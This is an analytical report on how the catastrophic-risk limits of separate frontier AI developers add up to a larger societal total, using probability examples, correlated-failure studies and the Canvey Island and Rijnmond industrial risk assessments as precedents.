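# Adding up the catastrophic risks that separate AI developers each accept

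## Why separately chosen risk limits add up to a larger total

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies acknowledge that their models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning an event above some stated severity, such as 1,000 deaths. For instance, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. All five have published a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

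Each framework covers one company's models, and most of its decisions concern one model at a time. People outside the companies are exposed to every company's models, so what matters to them is the total risk to society from all developers and all releases over a stated period. Every developer can judge correctly that its next release carries little risk, while the total is far more than any of them would accept alone.

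### How developers express risk

Safety engineers describe a risk by the probability and severity of a harm. A risk tolerance is the probability of a harm of a given severity that an actor is willing to accept over a period, such as at most one chance in a thousand per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. A risk threshold is the corresponding decision rule, under which an activity is unacceptable if its probability of causing harm of a given severity exceeds a set limit. Applying either one requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, and there is little data for unprecedented events.

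Developers have mostly avoided that estimate by using capability thresholds in place of a direct measure of risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold for helping people with a basic technical background, and a model that reached it needed a stronger set of protections, which Anthropic calls a higher safety level.

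However, a model's ability to cause harm does not determine how likely that harm is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in the Oxford-led review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. Two companies could adopt the same threshold and run very different risks if one sells access to anyone and the other sells only to a few hundred vetted laboratories.

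Developers also differ in what they compare a model with. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as the models already available. Ziosi and colleagues found several kinds of baseline in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. OpenAI measures its biology threshold against the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Meta's framework depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which becomes less likely as rivals release similar models. When the baseline moves in this way, every release can pass its marginal test while absolute risk climbs, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

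### Who chooses the limits

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also promised to explain how it had chosen them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Home governments may give input "as appropriate", but each company chooses its own thresholds. It may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of deployment, so two companies can both comply with limits that can't be added together because they are in different units.

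Four more companies have joined since, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six of the other eight signatories as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published a framework, but the risk from their models still counts toward the total.

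The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each signatory describes and justifies how it will determine whether a model's risks are acceptable. It defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and may add estimates of risk. It then applies a safety margin and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

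Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so with a word such as "moderate". They must judge the "overall systemic risk", which here means the various risks from one model taken together. Measure 1.1 allows a signatory to draw on estimates made jointly with other providers, but these are forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier, not estimates of the providers' combined risk.

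CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The improvement over earlier practice is that they must set this level in advance and cannot change it just before a release. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce the law behind the Code against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such enforcement can hold a signatory to its criteria, but the signatory still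 writes them. California's Senate Bill 53 takes the same approach. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, describe its thresholds and comply with what it has written, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### What developers have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would reach 54%.

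Those percentages measure the frameworks against a standard that SaferAI wrote, and SaferAI also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The scores are based only on documents, so a company with good but unpublished practices scores low. The findings on risk tolerance depend much less on SaferAI's scale, because any reader can check whether a document contains a number.

None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance that joins a probability to a severity, though some gave a severity alone. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. Meta used words rather than numbers to describe the outcomes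 it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the risk or the harm. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance, and nearly all of them scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input.

Where developers do state a severity, they use different ones, which also makes their limits hard to add up because a total has to use one severity throughout. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would count under xAI's line for misuse but would fall short of the number of deaths in OpenAI's definition.

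xAI did publish some figures with the look of a risk limit. As the Future of Life Institute recorded in a comparison of eight developers, xAI's framework of August 2025 has its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and keeps their rate of dishonesty below 1 in 2 on a benchmark named MASK. Both are test scores, and xAI tied neither to a specific threat scenario, so they give no probability that anybody comes to harm.

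Judging by the 2025 policies, no developer had put a number on the risk of catastrophe it accepts. Some of those policies have since changed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but according to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and is now on version 3.4.

### Whose tolerance is it?

A developer that wanted to fill this gap would first need to know whose tolerance to write down, which Campos and colleagues leave ambiguous. They define a risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They hold that regulators should in principle set it through a democratic process, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures in aircraft. Because AI has lacked such a regulator, they advise each developer to set and document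 a tolerance in the meantime, with public consultation.

There is a good case for the advice. A developer that states no risk tolerance still has one implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it loosens. However, the definition treats tolerance as a quantity for society as a whole, while the advice has each company set its own, and the definition gives no way to derive a company's tolerance from society's.

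Campos and colleagues give an example that can be read both ways: a tolerance of no more than a 10% chance per year that "an LLM", a large language model, enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If the 10% is society's allowance for all such models, a single developer whose own models reach 10% leaves nothing for other developers. If each developer may take 10%, five developers at the limit, with independent risks, bring the chance of at least one such event to about 41% a year. When Stelling and colleagues turned the definition into a scoring criterion, they left out society and wrote "the maximum amount of risk the company is willing to accept".

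### The size of the gap

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Five developers each release four models a year. Each release carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, here an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Society will tolerate a 0.1% chance of such an event per year from all of them together; this is the total limit. Any one release, considered alone, just fits within it. The year as a whole does not:

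5 developers × 4 releases × 0.1% = 2% a year

If every developer in the case had a rule that no release may carry more than a 0.1% risk, all five would have kept their rule all year. Yet the total risk is twenty times that limit, and even one developer's four releases add up to 0.4%, four times the limit.

Multiplication simplifies by treating the releases as separate hazards. The true total is lower if several models would give the same attacker the same help, and higher if one company's release leads another to relax its safeguards, as some frameworks permit. In either case, a limit on each release does not bound the total unless something also limits the number of releases and developers.

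Ziosi and colleagues list this among their open problems. They ask how to conceptualise risk so that it stays comparable between companies and reflects "ecosystem-level risk accumulation" when some developers measure marginal risk and others do not. They class the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, their label for problems where experts already agree on what to do. That looks optimistic, because elsewhere in the review they find little research on whether established aggregation methods work for frontier AI even within a single system, where one company holds all the information.

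To bring the invented case under its limit, somebody would first have to decide which developers to include in the total, how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, and whether a model counts from its public release or from the day staff begin to use it. The last choice matters because companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. They would then have to estimate the probability of each item on the list, which means translating capability thresholds and safety levels into chances of harm.

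Somebody with the authority to set the total limit must do so, and somebody must then divide it. An equal split of 0.1% among twenty releases allows each one 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000, and that share shrinks whenever a sixth developer arrives or an existing one releases more often. Somebody must also check that the real total stays within the limit, using information that competitors do not show one another. The EU has made a small start on this checking by requiring signatories of the Code to give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. The AI Office can therefore compare the signatories' acceptance criteria, but it cannot add them up while they are written as capabilities.

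## Adding risks across firms, releases and years

The 2% a year in the invented case came from multiplying 20 releases by 0.1%. Multiplying is a good approximation for small risks but fails for large ones, and it doesn't show whether catastrophes would happen separately or together.

Safety engineers recognized this problem long before frontier AI. Clemens (2000), in a journal for safety professionals, warned that analysts who judge hazards one at a time can miss the total risk. Clemens pointed out that the risks of independent hazards add up to approximately the risk of the whole system. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how large the risks are and whether they share causes.

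### The chance of at least one catastrophe

It is easiest to start from the chance that nothing happens. A release with probability p of causing a catastrophe has probability 1 − p of not causing one. If the releases are independent, so that a catastrophe from one would not change the probability of a catastrophe from another, the chances of no catastrophe multiply. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

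P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For the twenty releases in the invented case, the chance of a year without an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 0.999²⁰, or 98.02%, which leaves a 1.98% chance of at least one. The plain sum, 2%, is slightly higher because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice.

The plain sum of the risks is never lower than the true chance of at least one catastrophe, even when the risks are not independent. A regulator that keeps the sum under a limit therefore keeps the true chance under it too, provided the individual estimates are right.

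Nuclear engineers add risks in this way routinely, and IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the mathematics. It treats accidents as random events with a constant average frequency λ and no memory of what came before. The chance of at least one accident in a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the simple figure is about 5% too high. Beyond that the gap widens, as the invented case shows over longer periods:

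| Invented case | Releases | Plain sum | Chance of at least one catastrophe, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one year | 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Five developers, one year | 20 | 2% | 1.98% |
| Five developers, five years | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Five developers, ten years | 200 | 20% | 18.1% |
| Five developers, fifty years | 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |

The 100% in the last row is a plain sum, which gives the expected number of catastrophes. That is an average of one over fifty years, with a 37% chance of none. Random events also cluster, as in the IAEA's example of two "100-year" floods that arrive within a few years of each other.

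### Expected deaths and the size of disasters

An event's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If every catastrophe in the invented case killed 1,000 people, each release would contribute one expected death, and the year's total would be 20. Expected deaths are averages, so they can be added even when the risks are not independent, as the IAEA shows for accident frequencies.

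The deaths can be added only if no one is counted twice, though. Some of the people killed by one pandemic might otherwise have died in another, and no number of disasters can kill more people than are alive. This overlap is negligible for events that kill 1,000 people, but it is the main difficulty when the catastrophe is human extinction.

An expected 20 deaths a year could mean twenty separate fatal accidents or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 20,000 deaths at once. Engineers distinguish these cases with an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. The curves of two systems can be combined by adding their frequencies at each value of N. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use one system with 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and another with 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Together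 they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, and 0.01 that kill 100 or more. *Risk Curve*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, explains that the area under an F-N curve equals the expected deaths per year. In this example, the area is 10 × 0.11 + 90 × 0.01, or 2 deaths a year.

Limits drawn on the same graph do not add as simply. Suppose each of those two systems must stay on or below the line F = 1/N, and both just touch it, the first at 10 deaths and the second at 100. Since both are at their limit, consistency would require their combined curve to just touch a line twice as high. But Evans and Høj calculate that it reaches only 55% of the doubled line. It exceeds the original line by 10%. An analyst can therefore add the curves of several developers, but can't tell whether the total is tolerable by checking each developer against its own line.

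Curves can be added only when they describe separate events. At a nuclear site, an earthquake can shake the plant and also cause a tsunami that hits it, so the earthquake study and the flood study might both include the same disaster. The IAEA puts tsunamis from nearby earthquakes in the earthquake study and those from distant ones in the flood study. AI developers would need a similar rule for an attacker who plans with one company's model and writes code with another's. If both companies count the attack, the total includes it twice. If the attack kills 1,200 people and each company counts half the deaths, it falls below the 1,000-death threshold in both companies' figures and is left out of the total.

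A complete analysis would list every combination of sources that could be involved. For a site with two reactors and a pool of spent fuel, there are seven: each source alone, three pairs, and all three together. For n sources there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 31 for five developers and more than a million for twenty releases. Because the number grows so quickly, the IAEA expects analysts of sites with many sources to move towards cautious upper bounds instead. The simplest such bound is the sum of the individual risks.

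### Rates, totals and growth

A risk figure such as 0.1% is ambiguous without a unit. Nuclear analysts give events that arise over time a frequency per year. They give failures on demand, such as a pump that doesn't start when an operator switches it on, a probability per attempt, which must be multiplied by the number of attempts per year before it can be added to a yearly total. They also distinguish frequency per reactor per year from frequency per site per year, since a site may have several reactors.

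The invented case assigns a risk to each release, but much of the danger may come from people using the model afterwards. Suppose that each model carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe for every year in service, and that developers released twenty models each 1 January and never withdrew any. The chance of catastrophe in the first year would still be just under 2%. In the tenth year, 200 models would be in service, and the chance in that year alone would be 18%. Over the whole decade it would be about 67%, compared with 18% when the risk is per release.

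That variant overstates the total risk if users abandon old models for new ones. Setting a risk per hour of use avoids this problem, because a model adds to the total only while people use it. For example, if people used the five developers' models for 20 billion hours a year, at a risk of one in a trillion per hour, the yearly total would again be about 2%. If use doubled twice and the risk per hour stayed the same, the total would rise to nearly 8%.

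Aviation regulators faced this kind of growth in the 1990s. The United States averaged six fatal commercial accidents a year in 1994–96. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the number could rise to nine a year by 2007 if flight hours grew as projected and the accident rate stayed the same. Fatal accidents would then have increased by 50% without flying becoming any more dangerous for each passenger.

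In 1997 two national commissions recommended cutting the aviation accident rate by 80% within ten years, which on GAO's projection would have left about two fatal accidents a year. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the rate had fallen by about 65%, to one fatal accident in about 4.5 million departures. At that lower rate, the yearly number of accidents would return to its old level if traffic nearly tripled. Similarly, a developer can truthfully report that each new model is safer per hour than the last while the total risk from its models grows, if hours of use rise faster than the risk per hour falls.

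### When risks share a cause

The calculations so far mostly assume that the risks are independent, which is doubtful for frontier AI. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in a shared method could appear in all their models. One technique for getting around safeguards might also work on several companies' models in the same week.

TU Delft's *System Reliability*, another textbook chapter, compares a single chain with several chains side by side, each able to hold the whole load. The single chain fails if any link breaks, while the side-by-side chains fail only if all of them break. The public's situation is like the single chain, because any one developer can cause a catastrophe. For a given chance of each link breaking, positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, lowers the chance that the chain breaks but raises the chance that several links break together.

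Take two developers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people (again, invented figures):

| Relation between the two risks | At least one catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|
| The two never happen in the same year | 2% | 0% |
| Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Half of each developer's risk has a shared cause | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| All of the risk has a shared cause | 1% | 1% |

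The two percentages in each row add up to 2% because the expected number of catastrophes is the same in every row. A shared cause changes only how often catastrophes happen together. Moving from independence to a half-shared cause cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe by a quarter and makes a double catastrophe fifty times as likely.

However the risks depend on one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between the largest individual risk and the sum of all the risks. If the dependence is positive, the upper limit is slightly lower. Huseby and Dahl, in lecture notes from the University of Oslo, give bounds for systems whose parts tend to work or fail together. For a chain, which fails if any part fails, these bounds imply that the formula for independent risks gives the highest possible chance of failure. The yearly chance in the invented case then lies between 0.1% and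 1.98%.

At the bottom of that range, the invented case would meet its total limit of 0.1% after all. All twenty releases would have the same flaw, which would cause either no catastrophes or twenty. At 1,000 deaths per catastrophe, expected deaths would still be 20 a year, but there would now be a 0.1% chance of 20,000 deaths in one year, which would be practically impossible if the risks were independent. If the only limit were on the chance of at least one catastrophe, this would count as a twentyfold improvement, so there also needs to be a limit on much larger events.

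There is some evidence that models from different companies fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, put questions from ten families of benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also estimated how differently two models generate text from how much space a program saved by compressing their answers to other, open-ended prompts together. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, so the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of independent risks.

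*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much stronger pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and the shared transformer architecture as causes. These correlations probably overstate the shared flaws, because the error was measured as the forecast minus the outcome. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common.

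Wrong answers on tests are also a long way from catastrophes, which depend on attackers, security and safeguards as well as on the model. The two studies give a reason to expect positive dependence between developers' risks, but no figure to put into a calculation. Until there is one, the plain sum remains a sound ceiling on the chance of at least one catastrophe, while the chance of several at once needs a separate study of what the developers have in common. (Shared mistakes in the risk estimates themselves are a different matter, and can put the real total above the calculated sum.)

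### How much does one developer add?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues that judging models by their marginal risk makes unacceptable risks look acceptable. Krueger counts three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much. In the invented case, one developer's share, a fifth of the total, is also over the limit.

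Krueger also notes that a company whose next model would add too much risk can take smaller steps that each stay within its limit, while keeping the same overall pace. When N developers each add risk at the same rate, the total rises N times as fast, so ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% together. Krueger had seen no proposal to limit the rate of increase.

A baseline that moves with each release, the "post-AI" kind in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, hides the accumulated increase in risk. If twenty releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, the increase measured for the twentieth is only 0.1 points, even though the yearly risk is now 2 points above a fixed baseline. The gap is wider if rivals relax their safeguards in response, under the provisions that GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* discusses.

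A reader replied to Krueger with a case in which one developer's share is tiny. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then, meaning that it has made the AI safe enough not to do so. The first such AI settles the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later dangerous ones. The chance of extinction is the chance that somebody builds the AI, multiplied by the 90% chance that it is not aligned:

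Three developers: (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

Two developers: (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

One developer: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total risk. The first developer accounts for most of the risk, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is already small before the third is added.

Krueger accepted the correction and replied that the simple count is more accurate when the risk is smaller. Running the reader's formula with other chances of building the AI confirms this:

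| Chance that each developer builds it | Risk with three developers | Added by the third | Third developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.09 points | 33% |
| 10% | 24.4% | 7.3 points | 30% |
| 50% | 78.8% | 11.3 points | 14% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 2.9 points | 3% |

Krueger's count therefore works well for the invented case, where the fifth developer adds 0.39 of the 1.98 percentage points, almost a fifth. The reader's objection holds when individual risks are large. Krueger acknowledged that it also holds for small risks that share a cause. If all the developers' models have the same fatal flaw, one more developer adds nothing to the chance of at least one catastrophe.

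Neither exception makes marginal risk a good test of what is acceptable. In the reader's case, each of the three developers could truthfully report that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 points, for a total of 8.64 points across the three reports. If all three withdrew together, the risk would fall by 89.28 points, over 80 points more than that total. The reader conceded much the same point, that a marginal calculation leaves out the possibility that developers could coordinate. Krueger added that at such odds a developer has a selfish reason not to go first, since it would probably die too. It still lacks assurance that the others will also hold back.

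### Errors to look for in a total

- **Slicing.** Clemens describes an analyst who replaces "loss of a front wheel at highway speed" with the failure of single wheel studs, each harmless because the other studs take the load. A developer could do the same by splitting one release into many small updates.
- **Penalising thoroughness.** A long list of hazards may reflect a careful analyst, and a short one a careless analyst.
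- **Adding conditional probabilities.** The chance that an attack succeeds once somebody attempts it cannot go into a yearly total until someone has multiplied it by the number of attempts a year.
- **Mixing outcomes.** The IAEA warns against adding probabilities of core damage to probabilities of fuel damage, which are different end states. AI has more of these mismatches, since Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical harm, erosion of trust and violations of rights among its risks.
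- **Mixing averages with worst cases.** One deliberately pessimistic estimate can dominate a sum and make realistic estimates of other risks look unimportant.
- **Treating a blank as zero.** Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had defined a tolerance for misuse but none for loss of control. A total built from such documents would leave out a whole class of catastrophe.
- **Dropping the unit.** "0.1%" can be per release, per model per year or per developer per year, and these give very different totals.

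## Deciding what to count: the Canvey Island and Rijnmond studies

Adding up risks requires first deciding which ones to include. In the 1970s, public authorities in Britain and the Netherlands had to decide this for areas where many companies stored flammable or poisonous materials near people's homes. The British study covered a whole area and produced a total, while the Dutch study examined six installations in great detail but produced no total.

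### Canvey Island

Canvey Island lies in the Thames Estuary, east of London. In the 1970s it had about 33,000 residents, and the only two roads off it met at a single roundabout. Petrochemical plants and storage tanks stood on the island and along the shore to the west. Two companies also had permission to build oil refineries on the island.

Sir Bernard Braine, the local member of Parliament, complained that "piecemeal planning decisions" had ignored the islanders' safety. In July 1974 he held up the House of Commons with what he described as the longest back-bench speech for over a century. The government then held a public inquiry into withdrawing planning permission from one of the companies, United Refineries. The inspector recommended withdrawal. One of the inquiry's assessors suggested a study of the "totality of risks" in the area, including whether a fire or explosion at one installation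 could affect another. Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, records both Braine's and the government's accounts of these events.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, began the Canvey Island study in April 1976 and expected to finish that year, but it published the results in June 1978. Reliability specialists at the UK Atomic Energy Authority did most of the work. The employment secretary told Parliament that it was the first such inquiry in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 20 June 1978).

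On the island, the team studied a British Gas terminal for liquefied natural gas and two tank farms. The mainland sites included oil refineries, a plant that bottled liquefied petroleum gas and a fertiliser factory. The team also counted dangerous cargoes carried by road, rail, pipeline and water, and calculated the total risk both with and without the proposed refineries. It considered only major accidents, and it ran out of time to look closely at ships carrying ammonia, as Braine pointed out in Hansard for 1 August 1978.

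For each kind of accident, the team estimated how often it would happen and how many people it would kill. Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, explains that most of the frequencies came from historical records, because vessels had burst, pipelines had broken and trains had crashed before, though seldom with the worst consequences. The team therefore had little need for fault trees, diagrams engineers use to work out the frequency of an unprecedented accident from the failures that must combine to cause it. To find the combined risk to residents, the team assessed the risks in selected districts, five of them on the island.

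The HSE's deputy director general, Dunster, in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*, gave the main results. All the figures are chances per million per year:

| Plants counted | Risk of death for a person nearby: initial estimate | After improvements | Accident killing more than 1,500: initial estimate | After improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 530 | 130 | 1,700 | 300 |
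| Existing and proposed | 920 | 140 | 2,910 | 400 |

The first column of figures gives individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person is killed. The figures for accidents that kill more than 1,500 people describe societal risk, the chance that many people are killed at once. On the initial estimate, an accident that deadly would happen about once in 590 years at the existing plants, or once in 340 years if the companies built the new ones as planned.

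The improvements included building higher containment walls around tanks, installing water sprays to dilute escaping gas, and taking a liquefied petroleum gas pipeline out of service. The HSE concluded that, with these changes, the existing plants could continue to operate and the proposed refineries could go ahead. Braine called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic".

Both sides could cite the table. With the improvements and the new refineries, the area would have 400 chances in a million of a very large accident, less than a quarter of the 1,700 that residents already faced. The improvements alone would bring the figure down to 300, so building the refineries would raise the risk by a third. Individual risk would rise much less, from 130 to 140. The HSE's conclusion therefore looks stronger when judged by individual risk than by the chance of a disaster, and stronger still when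 the baseline is the plants before any improvements. The HSE had no numerical limit to settle the question, and Dunster wrote that it had proposed no criteria for accepting risks and mostly dealt with each case on its merits.

The HSE could require safety measures, but local authorities and the environment secretary made planning decisions. British Gas agreed to empty the pipeline. Occidental, the other refinery company, shelved its project for commercial reasons, and the government decided to reopen the inquiry into United Refineries' permission. By October 1981 the HSE had served three enforcement notices, all on one installation, and begun one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981). Castle Point Borough Council's *Major industrial accidents* lists two sites remaining on the island in the highest category of British major-hazard regulation.

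The study also found that none of the companies in the area had systematically examined and documented the few accidents that might seriously harm people outside their sites. An outside body trying to add up the risks therefore had no company estimates to collect.

### How the estimates changed in 1981

Most responses to the 1978 report concerned its method and the size of the risks, according to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The HSE commissioned more work and published a second report in 1981, with a revised method and "rather lower" risk estimates.

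A later British standard gives a rough idea of how much lower the second report's estimates were. According to an HSE document on tolerable risk, an advisory committee used that report to set a limit for other ports. The committee judged Canvey's risk to be just tolerable and set the limit at a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 500 people. It assumed that frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, which gives about 67 chances in a million per year for 1,500 deaths. The 1978 estimate for the existing plants after improvements was 300 in a million. If the limit closely matched the second report's estimates, they had fallen by about three-quarters.

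Some of that fall probably reflects better arithmetic rather than safer plants. The HSE had told the first team to err on the side of pessimism, and Dunster thought that the estimates of probability and of casualties might each be too high by as much as a factor of ten. If both were, expected deaths would be a hundred times too high. A simple check is to apply the initial individual risk of 530 in a million to all 33,000 islanders, which gives an average of about 17 deaths a year from major accidents. Dividing that by a hundred gives about one death every six years. Lees noted that there was generally a wide gap between the casualties such studies predicted and those that accidents had caused.

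Pessimism in the estimates matters less when analysts compare the same plants before and after improvements, because much of it affects both figures, but it matters a great deal when they compare a total with a fixed limit.

### Objections from the islanders

Braine objected that a figure for an area nine miles long hid the danger to families who lived beside the gas terminal. He guessed that their risk was ten times greater. The minister, Guy Barnett, replied that all five districts the team had assessed on the island were comparatively close to its three installations. Braine asked again for an assessment of the risk to the people nearest the terminal. He had good reason to ask for this as well as the overall figure, since a total does not show who bears the risk.

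He thought that perhaps the most serious flaw in the study was that it neglected how people would behave in a disaster. Evacuating the island would take several hours, and in most cases the HSE advised people to stay indoors and shut the windows. Braine asked who would have time to give that advice if a gas cloud was moving towards the houses. Barnett replied that the HSE would discuss emergency planning, and possibly another road, with the local authorities.

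The HSE caused further suspicion by removing from the published report a British Gas appendix on whether liquefied natural gas could explode in the open air. Braine, who obtained a copy, thought the company had played down the danger. In Hansard for 24 July 1978, the government explained that the paper differed from the rest of the report because it came from the occupier of one of the principal installations. That is a reasonable ground for separating a company's opinion from a regulator's findings, but the HSE could also have done this by publishing the paper with a label.

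Lees described weaknesses that no reply could remove. Data for such studies are often sparse, analysts can't be sure they have identified every event that could start an accident, and a single cause can disable several safety systems at once. These problems tend to make the estimates too low, while pessimistic casualty models tend to make them too high, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Lees added that some opponents accept an estimate but still hold that any chance of such a disaster is too great.

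### Rijnmond

The Rijnmond is the part of the Rhine delta between Rotterdam and the North Sea. About a million people lived there, alongside five oil refineries and what was then the largest harbour in the world. In 1976 the local authority issued a note on industrial hazards. Companies strongly criticised it, according to the appendix on the area in *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The authority responded by setting up a commission, COVO, which hired the consultants Cremer and Warner to test methods of risk analysis on real plants.

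The consultants studied six installations, chosen to cover several kinds of hazard, such as toxic and flammable materials, and storage under pressure or at very low temperatures. For each one they identified many possible failures and calculated how often each would occur. They then traced the possible outcomes of each failure with different weather, wind directions and sources of ignition to estimate deaths among employees and the local population.

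*Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant* (Cox and Comer, 1982) lists three forms of result: maps with contours joining places of equal individual risk, F-N curves, and average death rates. These were all for the selected installations, and the pilot study did not produce a total for the Rijnmond.

The study of six installations had been meant as a trial, and the authority still wanted to know the risk from the whole complex. A second project was listing every installation in the area that could cause a major accident. But when the authority looked for less laborious methods, Cox and Comer reported that the one that worked for six installations was much too laborious for the full list.

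Cox and Comer considered two methods. One was a simplified version of the original, which would use a computer and a small set of standard failures, each standing in for a range of similar ones and carrying their combined frequency. The set had to represent every failure without gaps or overlaps. Despite considerable effort, they found no way to choose the set without first listing all the failures. They therefore proposed quicker ways to make the list, such as a computer routine that would define the pipework failures, the largest class, from simple data.

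Their other option was to skip individual failures and estimate a plant's risk from a few features, such as its size, complexity and materials. Their simplest example describes each unit by the risk at the plant itself and the distance at which that risk reaches zero. An analyst could then find the risk at any house by adding the contributions from all the units within range. Cox and Comer thought this better suited to ranking hazards or surveying a very large number of plants.

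The authority also paid for a second opinion on the pilot. In Rijnmond Public Authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*, the Battelle institute checked the models of how materials escape, spread and explode, and recalculated selected cases to see how much different models would change the results. It generally agreed with most of the choices. This supports the estimates of consequences more than the estimates of frequency, which its review mostly didn't cover. Cox and Comer gave the relative frequencies of different failures priority over their absolute level. That is sensible for deciding which plant to improve, but comparing a total with a limit depends on the absolute level.

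### Knock-on accidents

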